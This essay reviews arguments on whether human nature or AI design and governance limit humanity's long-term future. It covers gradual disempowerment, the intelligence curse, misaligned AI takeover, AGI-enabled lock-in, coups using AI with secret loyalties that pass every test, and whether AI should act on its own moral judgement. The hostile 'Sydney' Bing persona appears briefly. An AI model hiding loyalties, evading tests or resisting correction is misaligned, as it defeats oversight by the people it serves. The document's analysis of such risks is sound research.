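An evolutionary future could come about in two ways. If technology stopped advancing, the practices that win under the final technology could stay dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change the competitors' values, so that even if people later gained the power to choose, they would choose with altered values. Assadi imagines an economy of digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Competition would favour minds that work harder or fear failure more, and the minds could gradually lose every trait that doesn't help them compete. In an extreme version, from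 Bostrom, they lose consciousness.

Three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that people dislike but that bring an advantage. States could agree not to use them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, then it is at least as likely as the absence of all three.

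Assadi doesn't argue for a particular probability, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms, a 60 percent chance that states also fail to coordinate if none forms, and a 60 percent chance that defence has no strong advantage if both fail. They must then accept at least a 22 percent chance (0.6³) of an evolutionary future. Lowering each figure to about 20 percent would bring that minimum below 1 percent.

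This lower bound depends on the outcome being inevitable, and modern life gives some reason to doubt that it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably make them more competitive. Their rivals have not displaced them. Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. Present wealth leaves room for inefficient choices, but population growth could eventually push incomes back to subsistence. Technology has also changed so quickly in recent history that competition has had little time to eliminate inefficient practices before the next change.

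AI might also let humanity escape competition. Stone Age people could not coordinate across the world, but AI systems that never age and whose goals do not drift could enforce an agreement for a very long time. However, if only some group of humans picked those goals, this could lock in the values of a few people, and Assadi would still count it as humanity choosing its future.

### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

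Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a more specific way competition could determine the future. They argue that large social systems serve people as well as they do because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work and thought. They believe this dependence may matter more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI replaced people, both kinds of influence would weaken.

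People mostly produce things for other people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US output, and workers have received around 60 percent of output for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI does her work more cheaply, she loses her income, and with it her influence over what the economy produces.

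CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the pressure of competition with an imaginary hammer factory. Its owner can buy robots that make hammers far faster than the line workers, and AI agents to run the business side. The owner may be fond of the staff, but a competitor who replaces them can charge less. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to apply to management, because firms that insist on human oversight would make slower and worse decisions.

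Other incentives also favour replacing human workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Human labour is subject to income tax, minimum wages and safety rules, and AI has few equivalent costs. People who expect machines to take over a job also have less reason to train for it, so human skills could decline before automation is complete.

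In the milder outcome, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy grows. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before full automation. If the model is right, a few years of rising wages would be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

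States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that check. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to recommend, draft and interpret laws that voters could no longer follow.

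The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear too, which limited how harmful a culture could become. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete. Harmful ideologies could then survive by spreading among machines.

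Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm has been small. The example is also weaker than it looks, because Sydney spread when people chose to post about it, so its spread still depended heavily on human interest.

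None of these losses has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI is used, and have no realistic way of getting it back. A society could depend heavily on AI and still be able to change course.

### Losses that spread

One objection is that some systems could make up for failures in others. For example, if workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make citizens depend on the government, reversing the existing relationship, in which the government needs citizens' cooperation because it relies on their taxes.

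Other fixes have similar drawbacks. If officials regulate AI-made culture to protect voters from manipulation, they gain power over what voters see and believe. Giving voters more power over officials makes the state more exposed to whatever has shaped the voters' opinions. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

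Kulveit complains that critics answer a worry about one system by relying on another. When he points out that people may lose their economic power, they say the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state may stop needing its citizens, they appeal to culture and democratic institutions, and when he questions those, they propose an economic or political fix. Each answer is reasonable alone, but relies on a system that the same loss of human usefulness is weakening.

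The complaint is fair against anyone who looks at one system at a time, but it doesn't show that all three would fail together. Much depends on the order in which they weaken. If most people lost their jobs while their votes still decided elections, they would have some years to change the rules, but they might not if automated policing and persuasion came first. Kulveit and colleagues allow for the systems weakening at different speeds but can't know which would weaken first.

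"Gradual Disempowerment" also concludes that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent human disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Even if both claims are right, they don't show that reducing competitive pressure would improve the future more than better alignment would.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, similarly argue that governments and companies gain from looking after people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. Silicon Valley companies offered programmers stock options, free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce and could leave. Governments build schools partly because educated citizens produce more for them to tax. If AI did the work, companies and governments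 would earn no return on these perks and schools.

The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that can fund itself from oil has less reason to invest in its citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger version of this incentive. Oil eventually runs out, and an oil state still needs people to run its government and army, whereas AI would keep improving and could replace those people too.

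One common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but doubt that anyone would fund the school. The parents would have no wages, and the government would gain nothing from educating children it had no need to employ or tax. Companies would not need ordinary customers to stay in business either, because the owners of land, energy, computers and robots could trade with one another and use the output for their own security, their pleasures or a colony on Mars.

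Competition between states makes generosity harder. A country that used its AI taxes to give everyone an income could fall behind a rival that spent the money on more AI. Drago and Laine compare this with ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. On this account, rulers could not keep whatever social structure they preferred, because one that lost wars would not last. AI could again favour states that rely on few people.

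Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is certain. Norway handled its oil wealth well, and they credit the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. Oman's rulers built a welfare state when revolt was a credible threat, but Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would threaten a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They favor building AI that makes people more productive, putting it under the control of individual users, and strengthening democratic institutions in advance. *Position* (2026) accepts the same diagnosis and argues that governments should pass "token taxes" on AI before they lose the incentive to.

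The incentive argument is stronger for a loss of economic influence than for a loss of political power. Automation would end most people's value as taxpayers and employees, but it would not by itself take away their votes. A leader who needs to win an election would still have a reason to care about unemployed voters. Drago and Laine therefore also need to show that elections would stop deciding who rules, or that competition would put governments that obey their voters at a disadvantage.

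### Whether markets and democracy would still work

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), think such arguments repeat Karl Marx's mistake. Marx identified real pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis. But he did not foresee that markets would respond by creating new kinds of work, and democratic governments by creating the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib consider whether three standard arguments for markets and five for democracy would still hold after transformative AI and the settlement of space.

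| Standard argument | Their assessment for the far future |
|---|---|
| Markets gather scattered information | Holds. AI can process more data, but much of what people want becomes known only when they choose at real prices |
| Markets allocate goods efficiently | Mostly holds. AI should make deals cheaper to reach and pollution easier to price |
| Markets encourage innovation | Holds unless new ideas run out |
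| Voting pools what many people know | Weaker, because technology will make individual predictions more accurate |
| Leaders who need many supporters provide public goods | Holds |
| Democracy makes promises to redistribute credible | Uncertain, because it depends partly on the threat of revolt |
| Elections correct mistakes | Stronger, because policy will be more uncertain and bad rulers could live much longer |
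| Democracy helps people with different values compromise | Stronger, because there will be more kinds of minds and conflict will be more dangerous |

They are not very worried that whoever first claims the resources of space will control them forever. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today. An owner can usually gain by selling a resource to someone who can use it better. Hoarding it encourages others to invent substitutes. If a company still has too much power, a democratic government can break it up.

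The US government broke up Standard Oil when the country's economy and army still depended on ordinary people, and wages rose after Marx's time while employers still needed workers. Neither precedent shows what would happen once people were no longer needed, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues are worried about.

Goldstein and Salib argue that redistribution could keep companies serving ordinary people even if AI did nearly all the work. If AI displaced most workers, the voters who needed help to survive would be a majority rather than a small, poor minority. The state could then use taxes and transfers to give ordinary people as large a share of spending power as it chose. They would remain the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making what people wanted.

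Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. Other writers rely on Hazem Beblawi's theory of rentier states, which applies to governments that live mainly on income from outside the domestic economy and need only a few people to collect it. In a typical Gulf state, the government owns the oil. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would have to tax production at home, and the owners could refuse to pay or shut production down. Goldstein and Salib add that redistribution would spread ownership, because people could use the money to buy shares in AI.

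Even if a single private company owned all AI labour, they think voters could easily seize it or regulate it heavily. They rely on selectorate theory, which says that a leader stays in power by pleasing a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to keep them there. If that group is small, the leader can buy it off with private rewards. If it includes half the electorate, providing public goods such as roads and schools costs less than bribing every member.

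But the model takes the size of the winning coalition as given, and AI might change it. A leader who no longer needed human soldiers and officials might stay in power with the support of a few people who controlled the machines, regardless of the constitution. A company that owned all AI labour might also supply the systems used by the police and the army, which would make the company hard to seize.

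Goldstein and Salib consider a version of this problem. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich accept democracy because the poor might otherwise revolt. The rich could break a promise of future payments once the danger had passed, but giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible. If AI made revolt impossible, the rich would lose this reason to share power.

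Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why revolt might remain a threat. New technology could give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, and AI agents with their own goals might come into conflict with leaders and demand redistribution. Neither possibility is very comforting, because the first would keep rulers responsive by making everyone more dangerous, and the second might lead to concessions to AI agents that did nothing for people.

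They also question whether human labour would become worthless. Even if AI were better at everything, its time might be so valuable elsewhere that it would still make economic sense to hire people for the remaining work. This is comparative advantage, and it could make human wages very high. The argument fails if AI is limited by a shortage of things people need to live, such as energy or land, because people would then have to outbid machines for them.

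Liberal institutions would need changes in any case. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and buy an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve a human, capping the AI share of the vote, or limiting how fast AI systems can reproduce. They accept that liberalism might achieve only 10 percent of what is possible, the same figure MacAskill gives for a future in which humanity survives, but they would still prefer it if no other system did better.

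### Rivalry and resistance

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen challenges the premise of gradual disempowerment by asking when humans were ever in control. He argues that any one person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit an individual. He expects AI to be similar and predicts "checks and balances forever". People were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply, he notes, so ownership of AI may be widespread, and AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to conspire.

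Cowen is right that rivalry can protect people, since rivals may stop one another from taking everything. But Kulveit and colleagues describe thousands of companies separately replacing their workers because their competitors are doing so, which requires no collusion among AI systems. Their argument also doesn't require that humans were ever fully in control, because an economy that nobody controlled could still serve people well while it depended on their work, and stop when it didn't. Cowen's point about ownership is a stronger objection, because people who owned a good share of the AI would have an income and some leverage without a job.

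In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force and people as onlookers. In his view, their feedback loops all make matters worse, and they leave out how people notice a danger and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and agricultural labourers later attacked threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be skilled professionals, who could be better at organising.

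People also act on what they expect. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors withdraw their money. Expectations of powerful AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He imagines people whose livelihoods depend on AI opposing those who have lost work or autonomy to it.

Institutions shape technology as well. In 1846, Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over track width. That decision had lasting effects, and early decisions about AI could too. Jedlička expects different regions to follow different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore thinks a uniform, worldwide slide into disempowerment is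 unlikely.

This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people passively accept their decline, but a weaker reason to expect their resistance to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Regional differences may not last either, if the places that protect workers fall behind those that don't.

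### Whether institutions would serve people they did not need

Most of this disagreement is about whether institutions would keep responding to people who were no longer economically needed. Goldstein and Salib think elections, property rights and taxation could keep governments responsive. Kulveit and colleagues think those arrangements have worked largely because the people they protected were useful. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* says that democracies might survive without needing their voters, but that this arrangement would be fragile and depend heavily on inertia.

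Most pensioners no longer work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, which suggests that votes and a sense of obligation can protect people who produce little. But pensioners were once needed themselves, and their countries still need their children and grandchildren as workers and soldiers. No country has yet had to decide how to treat a whole population that its economy and army did not need.

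The result of the repair test depends on who is right about this premise. If elections would still bind governments, ordinary rules on taxes and ownership could fix the problem without making people less selfish or competitive, so the limit would be one of design. If governments and companies would gain by blocking those rules, and had the power to, the limit would be human. Norway's handling of its oil wealth is some evidence that people with ordinary motives can adopt such rules. But Norway could share its oil money with little risk that a rival would overtake it. A country that shared its AI revenue might be less safe unless its rivals did the same, which would probably require the kind of agreement between states that Assadi describes.

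## Arguments that technical design and governance are the limit

Generous voters, sensible taxes and treaties between states can help only while people still decide what happens. If developers build AI systems that are far more capable than people and pursue different goals, the quality of human motives and institutions stops affecting the outcome. Human virtue would then matter only if developers had first given the systems the right goals.

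### If AI pursues the wrong goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that companies are trying to build machines that outthink people at nearly everything, and will succeed unless somebody stops them. Developers don't write a system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, without knowing what goals result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which shaped people to spread their genes but produced a species that invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. They argue that a powerful system with almost any strange goal would have a use for the energy and matter that people live on, and that it would win any conflict, leaving humanity no second attempt at building one safely.

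The main dispute is about whether developers can correct mistakes in time. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that developers can inspect and change every number in an AI system, whereas natural selection could not read or edit a brain. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, takes the danger more seriously but expects AI abilities to rise gradually. Engineers would then see similar failures in weaker systems first, and could use AI to help fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to take over may behave well for reasons that disappear once it is strong enough. Tests on weaker systems can narrow this disagreement but probably can't end it, because the two sides disagree about whether the results would hold for stronger systems.

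To call a takeover a long-run disaster, the argument must also assume that what follows would be worse than a human civilisation. Forethought points out that an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Most people would judge that civilisation to be worse, and this seems reasonable if the AI ended up with goals that nobody would endorse. But anyone confident in that judgement can't also say that nobody can compare one human future with another.

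Even if every premise is right, the argument shows only that alignment is necessary, not that it is the binding constraint. In MacAskill's formula, where S is the chance of survival and F is the value of a surviving future, removing all risk to survival adds F × (1 − S), and perfecting the surviving future adds S × (1 − F). Removing the risk adds more only when S is smaller than F. If a surviving future would be worth 10 percent of the best, as MacAskill thinks, survival is the larger problem only if the chance of it is below 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that low if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who puts it at 80 percent can accept much of their reasoning and still think that most of the lost value would come from a surviving future falling short of the best.

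Some of that other loss may also come from design, because a society could survive the arrival of powerful AI and then lock in bad goals.

### How AI could preserve a set of goals

Past rulers who tried to control the distant future failed because they died, their successors reinterpreted the founding texts, soldiers stopped obeying, or a rival invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, could remove all these causes of failure. They conclude that institutions built on AGI could probably pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

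Preserving a set of goals begins with recording them. A written constitution has gaps, and later judges fill them with their own opinions. An AI trained to understand and uphold the constitution holds far more detail than the text. It is also a computer file, so its owners can copy it exactly.

Files decay, but caretakers can repair them by comparing copies. For example, if a file has a trillion bits and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, caretakers could compare the copies every year and restore each bit to the value that most copies show.

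| Copies | Wrong bits expected after a million years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds of billions |
| 3 | 3 million |
| 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.000035 |

With seven copies, the whole file would almost certainly survive unchanged. But the calculation assumes that copies fail independently, and a war or a saboteur could damage all of them together. Storing copies in many places helps, but doesn't protect them from an enemy who can reach all of those places.

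The AI systems that do the daily work of government would keep learning, and their goals might drift. Their supervisors could reload the original system and have it check whether the newer ones still uphold the constitution. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Police and military robots would also obey the constitution, and would watch for anyone building machines that did not obey it. Finally, the arrangement requires that no outside power can overthrow it, either because one government dominates the world or because defence is so easy that nobody can conquer anyone else.

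Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his own case that this century could be the most important in history. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it hand-wavy and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing analysis, but they argue that lock-in would be feasible, and nobody has shown that it is likely.

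Their argument also assumes that alignment works extremely well. A ruler can't use an AI to preserve his goals if he can't give it those goals. Better alignment therefore lowers the risk that Yudkowsky and Soares describe but makes it easier for a ruler to preserve his goals permanently.

The constitution may also be unclear in new situations. If it promises every person one vote and a digital person then makes a thousand copies of herself, several answers about how many votes they get might be equally faithful to the text. Copying the original AI perfectly would preserve whichever answer it happened to favour, along with any mistake its makers never noticed.

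### Why the future might settle soon

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that whether history stays turbulent depends on whether the causes of its turbulence continue, and he thinks that advanced technology could end most of them. Past turbulence alone does not show that more will follow, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot.

Societies change partly because rulers die and children disagree with their parents, but advanced technology could remove both causes. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train a close imitation of it, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could have subjects who sincerely support him and might not need secret police. Choosing the preferences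 of new minds could also freeze the values of a free society. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works similarly, parents and companies could end it by making each new generation agree with them.

A zealot could also alter himself so that he could never doubt his faith, and social pressure could push ordinary people to do the same with whatever opinions were respectable at the time. Finally, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once scientists had discovered nearly everything.

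This can happen in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls the point where this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". Whether a government reaches it depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every period, with each period twice as long as the last, the government has about a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Past governments had no means of reducing the risk that steadily, and it isn't clear that AI would provide one, since every new measure could fail in new ways.

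MacAskill thinks AGI will probably arrive this century. When he wrote in August 2025, forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 77 percent chance of it by 2045. He also thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive growth in technology and industry, which could turn one country's small lead into dominance. Leaders would have a reason to build surveillance systems quickly to protect themselves from cheap biological weapons and persuasive new ideologies, and those systems would remain useful to them afterwards.

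Settling space could also lock in the distribution of power. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy. An early rule that gives star systems to whoever claims them first, or an auction held when one country is far richer than the rest, could therefore have effects that last as long as civilisation does.

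An early lead in space may be less decisive than this suggests. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (2026), written for Forethought, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse examine whether one country could keep its rivals on Earth. They estimate that it could build a system to shoot down rockets at launch for about $150 billion to $390 billion, which the United States could afford. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets quickly, destroying the interceptors or threatening war on the ground. The researchers give about a 5 percent chance that such a lockout would let the first mover dominate everyone else, and about an 85 percent chance that the first mover would have a large lead that rivals could still close.

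MacAskill estimates that about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as a considered guess. Even if it is too high, early rules would have far larger effects than most laws do, which strengthens the case that governance is the limit.

The wish to entrench power is plainly human. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229. People with better motives might entrench their values by gentler means. A liberal government, for example, might think it reckless to leave even a small chance that fascists would one day take over, and so make its own values permanent before anyone had found the mistakes in them.

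### Seizing power without followers

Nobody has ever taken over a country alone. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an attack on the Russian parliament building, but the elite troops they relied on refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to replace soldiers, officials and engineers would remove the protection that such refusals provide.

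They describe three ways it could happen. The head of a state or company could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Somebody could give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it passed every test and served its other users well until the person it was loyal to called on it. If armies bought that system, or engineers used it to build later versions, one insider's work could spread widely. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons in ways nobody else could match.

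The proposed safeguards are mostly technical and legal. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and pay outside auditors to search the systems for hidden loyalties. Companies could prevent any single executive from directing a large AI workforce unobserved. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and require it to put the law above any official's orders.

By the repair test, the limit here looks like one of design, because a robot army that refused illegal orders would stop an ambitious general without making him any less ambitious. But the general may be the one who decides what the robots obey. People with ordinary motives can adopt rules that restrain themselves. Constitutions have long divided control of armies, and banks and missile bases require two people to authorise a dangerous action. People usually adopt such rules while several groups still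 have the power to insist on them. A legislature has that power if it regulates military AI before the army depends on it, but may lose it if it waits until machines have replaced the soldiers. A dictator who already controls the legislature has no reason to accept the rule. The same missing safeguard can therefore be a design limit in one country and a human limit in another, or change from one to the other within a few years.

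Individual character also matters more when safeguards are missing. Forethought expects people who become world dictators to be unusually likely to have traits such as sadism, narcissism and psychopathy, and unlikely to hear anyone argue with them. If power stayed divided, one cruel person would do limited damage. So even someone who believes human nature is the underlying problem has a strong reason to work on governance.

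### Letting AI mediate and enforce

Besides preventing disasters, better design could remove some human limits that exist only because people lack good information or cannot trust one another's promises. War is the clearest example. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when fighting harms both sides and they could settle on the likely result in advance.

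For example, suppose two countries dispute land worth 100 to each. Country A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Country A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10, or 50, from a war, and country B can expect 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both. They may fight anyway because each exaggerates its strength and neither knows how strong the other really is, or because A could use its share to become stronger and demand the rest later.

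AI might help with both problems. An AI mediator that both sides trusted could study their secret military plans and propose a division without revealing them. Forethought also describes treaties that AI enforces. The two countries would agree on a treaty and train an AI to uphold it, and each would check that all the other's military and police systems were loyal to it. Neither country could then break the treaty if it changed its mind. The same method could end a commercial or military race that all the participants disliked.

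An AI treaty would be hard to verify. Engineers would have to work out an AI's goals from its internal numbers, and Forethought claims only that this will be possible in principle. Inspectors would also need to know that the system they examined was the one in use, and that no country had a hidden factory making robots loyal only to it. A permanent treaty would bring back the problem of lock-in, so the safest version would probably expire unless both sides renewed it.

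Enforcement works only if the parties want a deal. A leader who values conquest for its own sake, or who would rather destroy a holy site than share it, may reject every division a mediator could propose. AI that enforces agreements would therefore ease the limits set by mistrust and rivalry, but not those set by what people want.

### What character to give AI systems

Developers already choose how far their systems should do what people want. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* uses "character" to mean how obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic an AI is, and in what circumstances. According to the paper, working out which character AI should have and getting companies to build it are among the most valuable things anyone can do today.

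OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, so that the company's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, which override instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude puts more weight on ethical judgement. Anthropic wrote that past seizures of power needed the help of many people, and that it wants Claude to refuse to help, as some of those people might have refused. This is an attempt to restore by design the protection that is lost when machines replace soldiers who could refuse orders.

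In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview by Robert Wiblin (2026), MacAskill describes a spectrum of possible AI systems. At one end is something like a hammer, which its owner can use to drive in a nail or break a skull. At the other is an AI with goals entirely its own, which helps people only if they pay it or it happens to want to. He thinks the interesting debate is about where AI should fall between these ends.

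An obedient AI gives more power to whoever controls it, good or bad. An AI that acts on its own moral judgement can restrain a bad ruler, but if its judgement is wrong, nobody may be able to correct it, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe. One compromise is an AI that may refuse to take part in something harmful but may not deceive or fight the people in charge. Refusal would have been enough to stop the 1991 coup in Moscow, where the troops only had to stay where they were. It would do less against a ruler who could train a replacement that would comply.

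A sceptic can also say that companies have little choice, because customers and governments will pick whichever system does as they ask. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, reply that these constraints are loose, and that some changes bring large benefits with little sacrifice. For example, almost no paying customer needs help with a coup, so a company loses almost nothing by training its AI to refuse. They also argue that early choices can shape later ones, and that a smoother transition is valuable even if the effects on character do not last. These replies are most convincing for rare and extreme requests, and weaker where a bad trait is profitable every day, as flattery may be. An AI that tells lonely users what they want to hear could sell better than an honest one, and according to Wiblin, hundreds of millions of people already turn to AI with their most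 personal questions.

### Who chooses the design

The strongest reply to the design view is that people choose the designs. If a company sells a flattering AI because flattery is profitable, the fault seems to lie in the company's motives and its customers' tastes. A regulator could forbid it, but legislators have to create the regulator, and voters and donors choose the legislators. On this view, every design limit is ultimately a human limit, because it can be traced back to a decision by someone with ordinary human failings.

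The objection that human nature is the deeper limit, because people choose the designs, is serious only where the people in charge know about a better design and would reject it. People also choose the designs of bridges, but when a bridge collapses because an engineer misjudged the wind, nobody concludes that human nature limits bridges, because the same engineer would have built a sound one with a better method.

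Rivalry is the usual explanation for such a rejection, because a developer that stops to add safeguards may fall behind. The strength of that pressure varies from case to case. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), written for Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, since its real advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If that is right, American leaders who refuse to slow down are making a choice that competition has not forced on them. A country without that margin may have less freedom to slow down.

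Some writers on safety avoid the regress by treating good design as a continuing task. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system of machines, workers, managers and regulators, and that organisations drift towards danger when under pressure to cut costs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar idea in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A request for a polite business email doesn't reveal whether the sender will attach a malicious link, so training alone can't make the model safe. People also have to filter email, investigate fraud and update the defences when criminals adapt.

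On this view, the institution that finds and corrects mistakes needs improving, and engineers will never finish the job. Owen Cotton-Barratt partly disagrees in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), also for Forethought, which separates running experiments on alignment from understanding what alignment should aim at. He thinks that if AI could do the second kind of research well, the problem would be more or less solved, because the AI could prepare the rest. Until then, he warns, methods that worked on one generation of systems may fail on the next.

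Continuous correction has made flying very safe, but investigators learned a great deal from crashes that killed hundreds of people, and society survived to apply the lessons. Continuous correction would not work for a mistake that ended human control. The institutional view is therefore most convincing for harms that people can survive and notice, and it relies on someone else to prevent the rest.

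### The long reflection

If humanity's first choices about advanced AI and space could last for millions of years, postponing them might be wise. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued for such a delay, which he called the "long reflection". MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In such a state, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

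The case for waiting is that humanity would lose little on a cosmic scale. Galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, but Ord estimates the annual loss at about one part in five billion. A 10,000-year pause would therefore lose about one part in 500,000 of what humanity could reach. If the pause raised the expected value of the rest by even a tenth of a percent, the gain would be several hundred times the loss. People alive during the pause might see it differently, since it could last their whole lives and the benefits would go to others.

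Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 post, and his objections imply that it would cause the lock-in it is meant to avoid. Preventing everyone from making irreversible choices, he argued, would take something like a world government, strong enough to stop any group from leaving for other star systems or redesigning its children. That government would have good excuses never to end the reflection. The discussion might also become a search for acceptable opinions, in which people who wanted change learned to keep quiet.

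AI might shorten the long reflection by working out what people would conclude. Stefan Torges doubts this in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), an analysis for Forethought subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". Suppose an AI tries to predict what a woman will decide after long thought, and tells her the prediction before she decides. Torges sees three possibilities.

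- Only one prediction would still be true after she heard it. Either she would have acted that way regardless, so it didn't help her decide, or hearing it caused her to act that way, which is influence rather than reflection.
- No prediction would stay true, perhaps because she defies whatever anyone predicts about her, so the AI has nothing true to tell her.
- Several predictions would each come true if she heard them. If told that she would become generous she would, and if told that she would become cynical she would do that instead. The AI then makes her choice by picking which one to reveal.

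This is a good argument against replacing reflection with a forecast of its result. It is a weaker objection to AI that supplies facts, finds contradictions or describes how other people's choices turned out, and such help might shorten reflection by centuries. The argument does not settle whether people would still need generations to grow into better values.

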